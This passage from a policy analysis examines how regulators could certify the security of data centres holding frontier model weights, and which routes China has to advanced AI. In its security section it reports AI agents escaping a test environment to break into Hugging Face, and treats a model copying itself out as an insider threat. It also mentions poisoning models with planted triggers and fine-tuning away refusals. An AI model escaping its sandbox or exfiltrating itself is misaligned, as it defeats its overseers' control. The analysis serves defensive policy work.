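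The level of security the devices need depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. Someone who wants to train a forbidden model has to compromise many chips, while someone who wants to steal a model may need to compromise only one. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this testing would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. If the attacker had slipped in only one, the chance would be 0.1%. Certified data centres have to keep skilled attackers away from the chips until engineers can build an enclosure that reliably resists an attacker who has time alone with it.

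## Certifying that a data centre is secure

The US developer's weights are now on chips that a regulator has located in Malaysia, and the neocloud knows who its tenants are. The weights could still be stolen, so a certificate would have to establish how well the site could resist theft.

### Why one stolen copy matters

A provider that has rented chips to the wrong company can close the account. A developer has no similar remedy for stolen weights, because the thief can keep copies in several places and the developer can't delete them.

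A thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. A company that serves its own model can filter questions and answers and block people who misuse the model, but it can't do this on the thief's machines. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief with the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.

Every extra site that holds a copy of the model adds to the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance of losing the model to an adversary in any year. With ten independent sites, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and with thirty it is about 45%. One bad site can account for most of the risk. If nine sites each have a 0.1% risk and the tenth has a 10% risk, the total is nearly 11%, so a minimum standard for every site does more good than improving the best ones.

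How hard China would try to steal a model is less clear. Lohn (2026), who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April that China's reasons for theft used to be limited but were growing (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). The best models now help attackers find weaknesses in software, and Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, and a spy might want those lists more than the model.

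Lohn thinks China's incentives are still mixed. The Chinese government blocks American models at home and has reason to distrust a stolen one, because researchers have shown that 250 planted documents can be enough to build a hidden trigger into a model. Chinese developers mostly compete by offering free models that are good enough for many uses, and have tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year.

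If that estimate of the gap is right, stealing an ordinary chat model would save China around six months. A model that is unusually good at hacking and that its developer keeps from the public would be worth much more. Those are also the models that a know-your-cloud requirement would most likely restrict to certified sites.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND's scale comes from its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a site should probably be able to stop.

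| Level | Attacker the site should stop | What this could mean in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Someone tries passwords that leaked from another website |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | A criminal scans the internet for servers with old software |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A gang bribes a technician |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers | A Chinese intelligence unit tries the neocloud as one target among many |
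| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | Beijing orders its best unit to get this particular model |

An SL5 attacker has resources comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. At the 2023 rental prices Heim and Egan used, the computing needed to train a model like Grok 4 would cost about $1.75 billion, so a state that spent $1 billion stealing the weights could still save money. It might also get the developer's research notes.

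SL3 is too low for a regime aimed at China because it isn't meant to stop state hackers. SL4 looks like the natural minimum for covered models, with SL5 for the few that a government would badly want.

The scale is harder to use as a checklist because its levels describe attackers rather than specific defences. Two data centres could reach SL4 with different defences, so an assessor has to judge whether each set would stop the attackers that level describes.

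### What the highest level requires

In their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, data centre operators and government security specialists. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

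The model is kept in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside one building. (In confidential computing, "enclave" means an area of protected memory, which is much smaller.) Only machines that need to read the weights belong there. A larger network for researchers and less sensitive work surrounds the enclave, and neither network has any connection to the outside world.

Suppose a researcher wants to try a new way of running the model. She writes the program in the larger network, and colleagues test it and sign it cryptographically. The program can then run in the enclave, where the machines run only signed software. She can't write or change code inside the enclave. This inconveniences her, but it hinders an intruder much more, because he can't simply install his own tools.

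Even with signed software, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues say current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They also point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor for protection, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip to protect itself even if an attacker controls the server.

The building follows US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret information. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. Shielding keeps stray radio signals from revealing what the computers are doing. People enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case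 one has a flaw.

Thiergart and colleagues also count the AI model itself as an insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. They leave specific defences to a later draft, but the danger is already real. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face after reaching the internet through a server that supplied software packages to their test environment. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI cleaned that server on 4 July and that the agents were using it again by 8 July. A network with no outside connection would have closed that route.

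It would also make the Malaysian data centre useless for its present purpose, because customers can't reach a model on a sealed network. The draft is mainly for companies that use AI to automate their own research. RAND's separate 2026 design for inference data centres fits the Malaysian case better, so a regulator would have to draw on both.

### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

The draft also limits how much data can leave a weight enclave. Hardware on the outgoing connection sets the limit, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't raise it.

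The trillion-parameter model takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

- At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it out in 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
- At 1 megabit per second, he would need 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

Guards are unlikely to react in time to a theft that takes 13 minutes. They have a fair chance of noticing one that takes 93 days, particularly because the thief would have to use the whole connection and block answers to all other users.

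The slow connection is still useful. At 1 megabit per second, it can carry 10.8 gigabytes a day, or about 5.4 million answers of 500 tokens each. The 758 H100s in BIS's threshold could produce roughly 6.5 million answers a day, so the limit would reduce the developer's output by about a sixth, or less if it compressed the text.

The method works less well for large services. If the connection is just wide enough for all the answers, the time a thief needs falls as the number of chips rises:

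| H100s serving the model | Text sent per day | Connection needed | Theft using the whole connection | Theft using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | 13 GB | 1.2 megabits per second | 77 days | About 2 years |
| 7,580 | 130 GB | 12 megabits per second | 8 days | 77 days |
| 75,800 | 1,300 GB | 120 megabits per second | 18 hours | 8 days |

A company could divide a large service among many enclaves, each with its own slow connection. A thief could still take a different part of the model from each enclave, but would have to break into all of them.

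A thief can also halve the time needed to copy a model out by storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight, though the model loses some quality. Pictures and video take up far more space than text, so a service that produces them needs a faster connection. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limit works only when the model is much larger than the data that has to leave the data centre. They suggest saving capacity by sending out only the final answer, without the text a model writes while reasoning. They let each operator choose its own limit, but a certificate would need to specify a number, or at least a minimum time for a theft.

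Limiting a data centre's network connection does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, so the limit works only if people are also checked as they leave.

### The certificates that data centres already have

If the developer asked the neocloud for proof of security today, it would probably get a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Both are useful, but neither standard was designed specifically to prevent model theft.

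| Document | What it covers | What is missing for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm's report on the company's security controls | No set level of attacker, and the company largely chooses its own controls |
| ISO 27001 | An auditor's certificate that the company manages information security systematically | Shows a working process, which may accept a risk the developer would not |
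| NIST SP 800-53 | A US government catalogue of detailed controls | Needs additions for AI chips and weights, and is not itself a certificate |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | European requirements for AI data centres and cloud platforms | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it |
| SL5 Standard | Draft additions to the NIST catalogue | Unfinished, and rules out outside customers |

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares the widely used American and international standards with the needs of AI training in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). It concludes that the standards work well for the ordinary data centres they were designed for but leave several gaps when a data centre holds a frontier model.

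Traditional security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving the building. But most traffic in a training cluster passes between chips, too fast for ordinary inspection tools to handle, so an intruder who is already inside may go undetected.

The foundation also finds that current standards don't cover checkpoints well enough. Checkpoints are copies of an unfinished model that engineers save regularly, because they could otherwise lose weeks of work in a crash. Each copy is complete and portable, and a thief could take one from a backup server without going near the AI chips. The foundation recommends protecting backup storage as strictly as the most privileged systems.

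The foundation is also worried about the management network. Each server has a built-in controller that lets staff restart the server or update its firmware remotely. An attacker who takes over the network connecting these controllers can spread through the whole cluster.

Its remedy is to keep the NIST catalogue and add requirements for AI, as the SL5 draft does. This is sensible because auditors already know the catalogue and many companies have met parts of it. But the foundation looked only at training sites with one owner and one tenant. The Malaysian neocloud has many tenants and mostly runs finished models, and the foundation warns that such cases are more complicated.

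### What happened when analysts tested 25 providers

Tests by SemiAnalysis, a chip and data centre research firm, suggest that some neoclouds have trouble with much simpler problems. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. They logged in as ordinary customers, compared the software with published lists of safe versions, and looked for mistakes in the provider's setup. They used only flaws that were already public and told the providers what they found.

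In the worst case, a provider let its tenants share one control system, against the software maker's advice. Much of the software was more than two years out of date. In an afternoon, the analysts built an attack that let one tenant run programs on another's machines, and demonstrated it on a second account of their own. A real tenant on the same system was selling access to open-weight models, so its customers' questions were exposed too.

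At another provider, the analysts got a monitoring page that was supposed to show only their four servers, but the key behind it gave access to the records of every tenant, including banks, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country they were testing in. On a third cluster, a mistake in the network settings let them see 80 machines, though their own four couldn't reach one another.

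Several providers were still vulnerable to an attack that used a flaw in container software, which Nvidia had already fixed. Containers let several customers' programs share one machine, and the attack broke out of the container and took control of the machine underneath. In those tests that machine was a virtual one, which left a second barrier that the analysts did not try to break through. They present this as a good example of why a provider needs more than one layer of defence.

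Advanced network cards pose a subtler problem because they contain a small computer of their own. At least one host let its tenant access that computer. A dishonest tenant could install software there that would remain after the provider wiped the server for the next customer. If the next customer were the US developer, it would be putting its weights on a server that still held the dishonest tenant's software.

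The analysts did not try to steal a model, but an attacker who can run programs on a tenant's machines can probably read what the tenant has loaded, including unencrypted model weights.

The tests don't show what share of the industry is insecure, because the published cases are examples. One provider blamed its mistakes on the rush to get machines ready for the test, so that case may exaggerate the danger to real customers. In other ways the tests were easier than a real attack, because the providers knew that SemiAnalysis was coming and a state attacker could also use flaws that nobody has published. SemiAnalysis ranks providers and sells research about them, which gives it a reason to make the findings sound dramatic, though it says the providers confirmed or demonstrated fixes within its 90-day deadline.

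On RAND's scale, a site that can be breached through a flaw published long ago hardly reaches SL2, because a professional criminal looking for easy targets would find the flaw. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reports that the lowest-rated providers in an earlier ranking lacked even SOC 2 or ISO 27001.

### The US programme for approved data centres

The nearest thing to a government certificate for AI data centres was an export programme run by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created it in October 2024 by extending to data centres a programme that BIS had long run for other goods. A "validated end user" is a foreign company that BIS has checked in advance, so American suppliers can ship to it without a separate licence each time.

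BIS wanted data centres that house advanced AI to have strong physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The reward for meeting its standards was approval, which allowed a data centre to get its chips sooner.

A company had to satisfy conditions on itself, its customers and its country:

- It needed a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centres, or a credible plan to meet them, under the guidelines BIS published. It also had to show that it would follow US export law and respect human rights.
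- The company, its parents and its subsidiaries had to be free of ties to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that BIS restricts.
- It might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers, accept limits on whom it served and how much computing it supplied, and let US officials inspect the site, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.
- Its government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure.

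This combination closely resembles a know-your-cloud requirement because it covered customers, location and site security in one approval. But it was voluntary and was meant to decide who could receive chips. A developer could still send its weights to a data centre that had never applied.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 changed the programme while it was still new. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes two new versions of the programme, "universal" and "national", and a set of basic security duties that would start on 15 January 2026. BIS announced before that date that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. It is unclear whether any data centre was ever approved under the programme, so it offers a useful set of conditions but no record of how well they worked.

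CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, an unofficial copy of the regulations, still included the guidelines on 26 August 2026. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule then removed the data centre authorisation, the control on closed model weights, and two exceptions that had let companies ship some chips without a licence.

It is not certain whether the original 2024 version of the data centre programme survives. BIS describes this part of the November rule as undoing the Diffusion Rule, but the programme is three months older than that rule. Holland & Knight lists the whole authorisation as removed, and a data centre that wanted to rely on it should ask BIS before shipping anything.

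A narrower BIS rule from July 2026 lets named Emirati companies and American AI companies receive advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates without the usual licences. The regulations list approved companies, but a site certificate would also have to name the building, because one company can run both a secure data centre and an insecure one.

### How certification could work

If the neocloud wants a certificate so that it can run the US developer's most capable model, someone has to set the requirements, check that the neocloud meets them, and act if it later fails to.

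A regulator would start by matching models to levels, perhaps SL4 for most covered models and SL5 for a handful, and would then need a standard for each level. The SL5 draft could supply much of the detail on chips, doors and staff, but the regulator would have to write different network rules for a site with customers. It would also have to specify which part of the site the certificate covers. Nanos and colleagues found that one Microsoft Azure environment passed required checks while another had a graphics driver that was too old, and a single certificate for all of Azure would not have shown this difference.

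Choosing the assessor is harder. Under the SL5 draft, the operator's own security chief approves the site. This may suit a developer protecting its own model, but a regulator could hardly accept it. A private firm would be more independent, though it would still want the data centre to hire it again. SemiAnalysis has faced this kind of pressure: after it published an earlier finding, the provider's marketing staff twice asked it to remove or reword the sentence stating it. A regulator could avoid most of this pressure by choosing the assessor itself and charging every data centre a fixed fee.

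Government assessors could use secret intelligence about how state hackers work, which private firms can't normally see. But governments may not have enough assessors. Lohn describes the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, as understaffed after layoffs and unsettled by shutdowns and uncertain leadership. American officials would also need Malaysia's permission to inspect a data centre there.

The assessor should attack the site as well as read its paperwork. Even a good team of ten with a month can't imitate 1,000 experts with several years, so for SL4 and above it makes sense to give the team a head start. The neocloud could give it an ordinary administrator's account and place a 1-terabyte dummy file where the weights would be. The team would see how much of the file it could get out and how long the guards took to notice. The NIST catalogue already calls for regular tests such as this, though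 it leaves their frequency to the organisation.

There are no accepted rules for test attacks on data centres at the top security levels. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked specifications for these attacks as the second most cost-effective way to improve AI security, after a shared library of security resources. They ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Irregular sells both test attacks and audits, but the recommendation to write specifications still seems right, because without shared rules a data centre could hire whichever team tests it least rigorously.

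A yearly renewal would be too slow for software. SemiAnalysis updates its list of minimum safe versions every day, and a certified site could run a similar check automatically and send the results to its assessor. The full test attack could take place once a year, or after any major change to the building or network. However, the Atlantic Council finds that the institutions for discovering, reporting and fixing software flaws were not designed for cloud infrastructure and don't meet its needs, so a site could pass every automatic check and still have a serious weakness that published lists don't cover.

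Finally, the regulator must be able to withdraw a certificate. If the decryption key is kept in a separate service, the developer can then stop releasing it to machines at that site. Doing so immediately would cut off every customer, so it is best reserved for an intrusion or a flaw that an attacker could use right away. For lesser faults, the regulator could set a deadline and bar new models from the site until the neocloud fixes the faults. SemiAnalysis's experience suggests that short deadlines are realistic, since one provider fixed a serious vulnerability within a week.

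The threat of losing certification gives data centre operators a reason to hide break-ins. A regulator could reduce this by punishing concealment much more severely than the break-in. It should also tell operators in advance that an honest report will usually lead to a repair deadline rather than closure.

A law has to make the certificate compulsory. Lohn wants mandatory federal security rules for large AI developers and notes that the laws in California and New York contain only general requirements. He suggests that if Congress doesn't act, CISA might be able to issue orders to AI companies, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways. An American agency would struggle to give orders to the Malaysian neocloud. But a law could forbid the American developer from sending its weights to an uncertified site, and the neocloud would then have to get certified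 or lose the customer.

### Whether the provider's own staff count as a threat

The neocloud's certificate also has to specify whether it covers the neocloud's own employees. RAND's SL3 already includes insiders, but a developer could take that to mean only the developer's employees.

Much of the industry leaves at least some provider staff out of its threat models. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist. The technicians who repair the servers are best placed to carry out such an attack. The industry has practical reasons for trusting them, since somebody has to replace broken parts, background checks are slow, and a provider whose staff stole a model would lose most of its customers.

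A provider's interest in its reputation doesn't stop an employee from helping an adversary if the employee needs money or a foreign government threatens their family. One employee may also have a great deal of access. On one cluster that SemiAnalysis tested, a single key belonging to the provider gave full administrator rights on every machine.

Leading AI developers don't seem to rely on trust either. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent whole machines with no provider software on them, and generally let the operator read information about its systems but not change them. Confidential computing would go further by hiding the decrypted weights from the operator.

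The SL5 draft treats insiders as one of the main dangers. It sorts staff into five grades. Only those in the highest grade may enter the protected area without an escort, and only with a colleague of the same grade. Everyone else must be escorted at all times, including engineers who come to fix the cooling. Any important operation on the weights needs two people's approval. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a determined intelligence service, and they list government help as an open question. For the Malaysian site, Malaysia's government would be the one best able to check local staff, and the US government would have to decide how far to trust the results.

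Certification can address a dishonest employee better than a dishonest company. A certificate that didn't cover employees would offer little protection against China, because bribing or threatening a technician is probably easier than breaking good encryption. Assessors can test for this by giving their team a technician's badge and account. They can't do much about a neocloud whose managers are all involved in the theft, or a host government that orders the company to hand over the machines. Keeping the encryption key from the neocloud gives some protection against its managers. To guard against the host government, the old export programme relied on official assurances, which may be all that a foreign regulator can get.

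### What operators can claim today

No data centre appears to hold an independent certificate for any of RAND's five security levels. Operators normally advertise SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but neither corresponds to a RAND level. A company could call itself SL3 or SL4 on its own judgement, and a customer would have no agreed way to check.

No data centre can realistically claim SL5 yet. The task force behind the draft, whose listed contributors include senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and some of the chip features it wants take years to develop. If a regulator demanded SL5 for covered models now, the US developer would have nowhere to run them. A workable regime would probably start with a demanding SL3 that explicitly covers the provider's staff, and set a date for moving to SL4. Until that date, a certified data centre would keep out criminals and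 careless neighbours, but a Chinese intelligence service would still have a good chance of getting in.

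## Judging which routes to AI an adversary loses and which stay open

Even if site certificates worked perfectly, a Chinese intelligence service could get advanced AI by opening an account with the model's developer under someone else's name, downloading a slightly older model for free, or running a stolen model on chips it already owns. The effect of a know-your-cloud requirement depends on what each route offers and how easily an adversary can switch when one closes.

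### Rented chips

Analysts add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies got about a fifth of their computing power from data centres abroad. The share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if only computing suitable for training the most advanced models is counted. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, has a similar estimate. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report, gives the institute's figures as 1 million H100-equivalents of remote access in 2026, out of a Chinese total of 4.6 million.

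These numbers are rough, and in April ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third. But rented chips matter to China's best developers. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those developers could only have rented or smuggled.

As written, the November threshold would cover nearly all of this computing power. To stay below 758 H100s at each site, Chinese firms would have to spread 1.2 million of them over about 1,600 unconnected data centres. But about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia.

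The threshold is much weaker against small users. Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. A purchase as small as Shenzhen University's would fall far below the threshold, so the rule could miss many customers even if it covered almost all rented chips.

The effect also depends on how many licences BIS grants and how much computing leaks through intermediaries. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule actually stops delays China's frontier computing by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. The percentages in these three cases are only illustrative:

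| Case | Rented computing the rule covers | Share BIS refuses | Share that doesn't leak | Computing stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% | About 8 months |
| Middling | 80% | 75% | 80% | 48% | About 5 months |
| Lax | 50% | 50% | 70% | 18% | About 2 months |

The exemption for recommender systems could move the rule towards the lax case. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company. ChinaTalk thinks that company is probably ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations. Chris McGuire, the former US official, warned that a broad reading of the exemption could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". ChinaTalk is also unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all.

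Early signs of an effect come mostly from unnamed sources. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, says the Beijing developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. It also says Moonshot has scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is trying to rent in Europe instead. Section 744.24 applies in Europe too, so renting there should help Moonshot only if it stays under the threshold, gets a licence or finds a provider that breaks the rule.

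American data centres would be a better option, since the rule doesn't cover them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* raises the possibility that China's rentals will move from Johor to the suburbs of Washington. The United States would have room for them. SemiAnalysis had expected Chinese cloud companies to lease nearly 4 gigawatts of capacity abroad by 2029, while American data centres should have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Unless Congress covers American data centres too, the rule may mostly change where Chinese companies rent.

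### Stolen weights

Certification works best against theft. Suppose again that ten sites each have a 2% chance of losing a model to an adversary in any year, which gives a total risk of 18%. If certification cut the risk at each site to 0.5%, the total would fall to about 5%. But the developer also keeps a copy, and if that copy still carried a 2% risk, the total would be nearly 7%.

An adversary that steals a model doesn't need a cloud provider if it has its own chips. A trillion-parameter model runs on 16 H100s, and Chinese organisations already have hundreds of thousands of comparable chips.

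There is little public evidence on how often states try to steal weights. Lohn's list of what China had done to acquire American AI included recruiting experts, smuggling chips and copying models through their outputs, but not stealing a leading model's weights. ChinaTalk asks whether China will put more effort into stealing models now that it has fewer chips to rent. If so, the November rule has made theft more attractive while also dropping the US control on closed weights.

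### Accounts with hosted models

A know-your-cloud requirement does almost nothing to stop an adversary from using a model through its developer's website. The adversary doesn't access the weights or rent chips. The cloud provider's customer is the developer, which passes every check, and the model stays in a secure data centre.

State-linked users have already taken this route. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models with different jobs and used Anthropic's models to run a series of attacks on real victims. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns and surveillance.

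In one case from that report, a user whom Anthropic considers likely to belong to China's military asked Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Moonshot secretly passed the question to Claude, Anthropic's model, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. The case is especially awkward for a regulator because the user may not have known that an American model was involved, and Anthropic's formal customer was a fraudulent account.

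Anthropic says Moonshot used 5,380 such accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, and relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day. A developer that checked only its heaviest users would probably miss accounts like these.

The published OpenAI case concerns a company more than a state. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with the company Moonshot.

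Developers have an advantage over cloud providers because they can see what users ask. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu first targeted the hacking abilities of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, but switched to an older model when it found the defences too strong. This is Anthropic's account of its own defences, so it deserves some caution. Still, a regulator worried about hosted models would get more from identity checks and monitoring by the developer than from anything a data centre can do.

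A resale market makes the developer's checks harder. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that a congressional committee found that three intermediaries offered Chinese companies and universities access to closed American models. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax ran such a service through an undisclosed shell company.

### Distillation

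Chinese developers can also distil hosted models, ideally copying their reasoning as well as their answers. Companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its figures in September were much higher:

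| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

Anthropic has given some evidence for its accusations. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains that the Alibaba accounts all used the same fixed instruction, which drew out Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic concluded that they belonged to one coordinated effort. TechInformed reports that Anthropic matched details attached to some of the February requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model that month, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day, and ordinary customers seldom move so much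 traffic so quickly.

Outsiders can't check the logs, however, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The FBI and two other US agencies gave the claims some support on 8 September by naming six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. It is unclear how far the agencies relied on their own evidence.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to changes in architecture and not to distillation, which doesn't address whether Moonshot queried Claude through false accounts. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese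 company that Anthropic later accused too. He calls distillation a common industry technique and the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The technique is common, but this doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

Limits on rented chips would do surprisingly little to stop distillation. Suppose Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, or about 150 billion tokens in total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a trillion-parameter model once on all of them would take:

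6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10²³ operations

The 758 H100s in BIS's threshold could do that in about five weeks at 40% of their peak speed. The Chinese developer would first need far more computing to train the underlying model, but it can train that model at home or start from an open-weight one.

The developers' own defences seem to matter more. The Reuters report says that better safeguards have helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and have slowed Moonshot, and that Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. One developer's precautions may therefore shift distillation to whichever rival has the weakest ones. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic, as its title suggests.

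US law doesn't clearly prohibit the practice. Lohn is unsure whether the laws on computer crime, copyright or economic espionage cover it. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and to consider sanctions such as adding them to the Entity List. Lohn thinks the bill "might not have the teeth to fully live up to its title", but could help establish that the practice is illegal. The bill isn't among the three that congressional negotiators reportedly agreed to put in the defence bill. Sanctions could hurt Alibaba, which has a large foreign business, more than a start-up that already expects to lose access to American technology.

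### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model without opening an account, renting access or stealing the weights. Regulators can't enforce a rule about certified data centres on these copies, because nobody knows how many exist or where they are, and the developer can't switch them off. Their only real chance to restrict access is before release, when they could forbid a developer to publish a covered model.

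A US rule against publishing open models would help less now than it once would have. Lohn notes that Chinese companies have overtaken American ones in open models, and the rule would not stop Alibaba or Moonshot from publishing theirs. For North Korea or a criminal group, a free Chinese model may be the best one available.

Estimates of how far these models trail the closed ones vary by source and date. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months in September 2026. An Epoch AI comparison of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found a gap of six to seven months. The Tom's Hardware article forecasts that curbs on chips and distillation could stretch the lag to nine months.

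An adversary that downloads an open model gets roughly what the leading developers had six months ago. Requiring closed models to run in secure data centres might therefore keep a new dangerous capability from most adversaries for about six months, provided nobody steals the model or abuses an account. After that, securing the closed model still protects its owner's business but does much less to keep the capability from anyone.

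Controls on rented chips could help indirectly by delaying the next Chinese open model for everyone who planned to download it.

### Buying, smuggling and making chips

An adversary that has its own chips can avoid cloud providers, and some chips can still be bought legally. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for shortages. These cards suit simpler work better than training large models. Licensed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 have stalled.

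Smuggling has supplied China with much more computing power than most individual cases suggest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so substantial evidence supports the low end of the range.

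Trade records suggest the same. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ, but seldom by a factor of six. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) goes further and says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

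A location check directly counters smuggling by exposing chips that have left for China. But it does nothing about chips already there, and the hundreds of thousands smuggled before 2026 will keep working for years. A customer check also helps by exposing buyers that exist only on paper.

China's own chip production is the only route that checks on cloud providers or chip buyers cannot affect. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) Senate testimony, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Huawei's output would equal roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100s, less than half of what Chinese companies rent abroad. Feith and the institute both favour tighter controls.

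The Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware cites imply higher output. They put Huawei at 1.6 million chips in 2026 and other Chinese companies at about 1.3 million more. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, so Huawei's 1.6 million might equal 200,000 to 320,000 B300s. Either Huawei has exceeded the institute's estimate or many of its chips are older models. But even 320,000 B300s would be less than 5% of the estimated American output. Epoch AI similarly expects Huawei's chips to have less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships this year, and thinks a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle.

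Huawei says it will release its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. For now, China's own chips are enough for the security services to run many copies of existing models, but they can't replace the computing power that the country's leading developers rent.

### How much time denial buys

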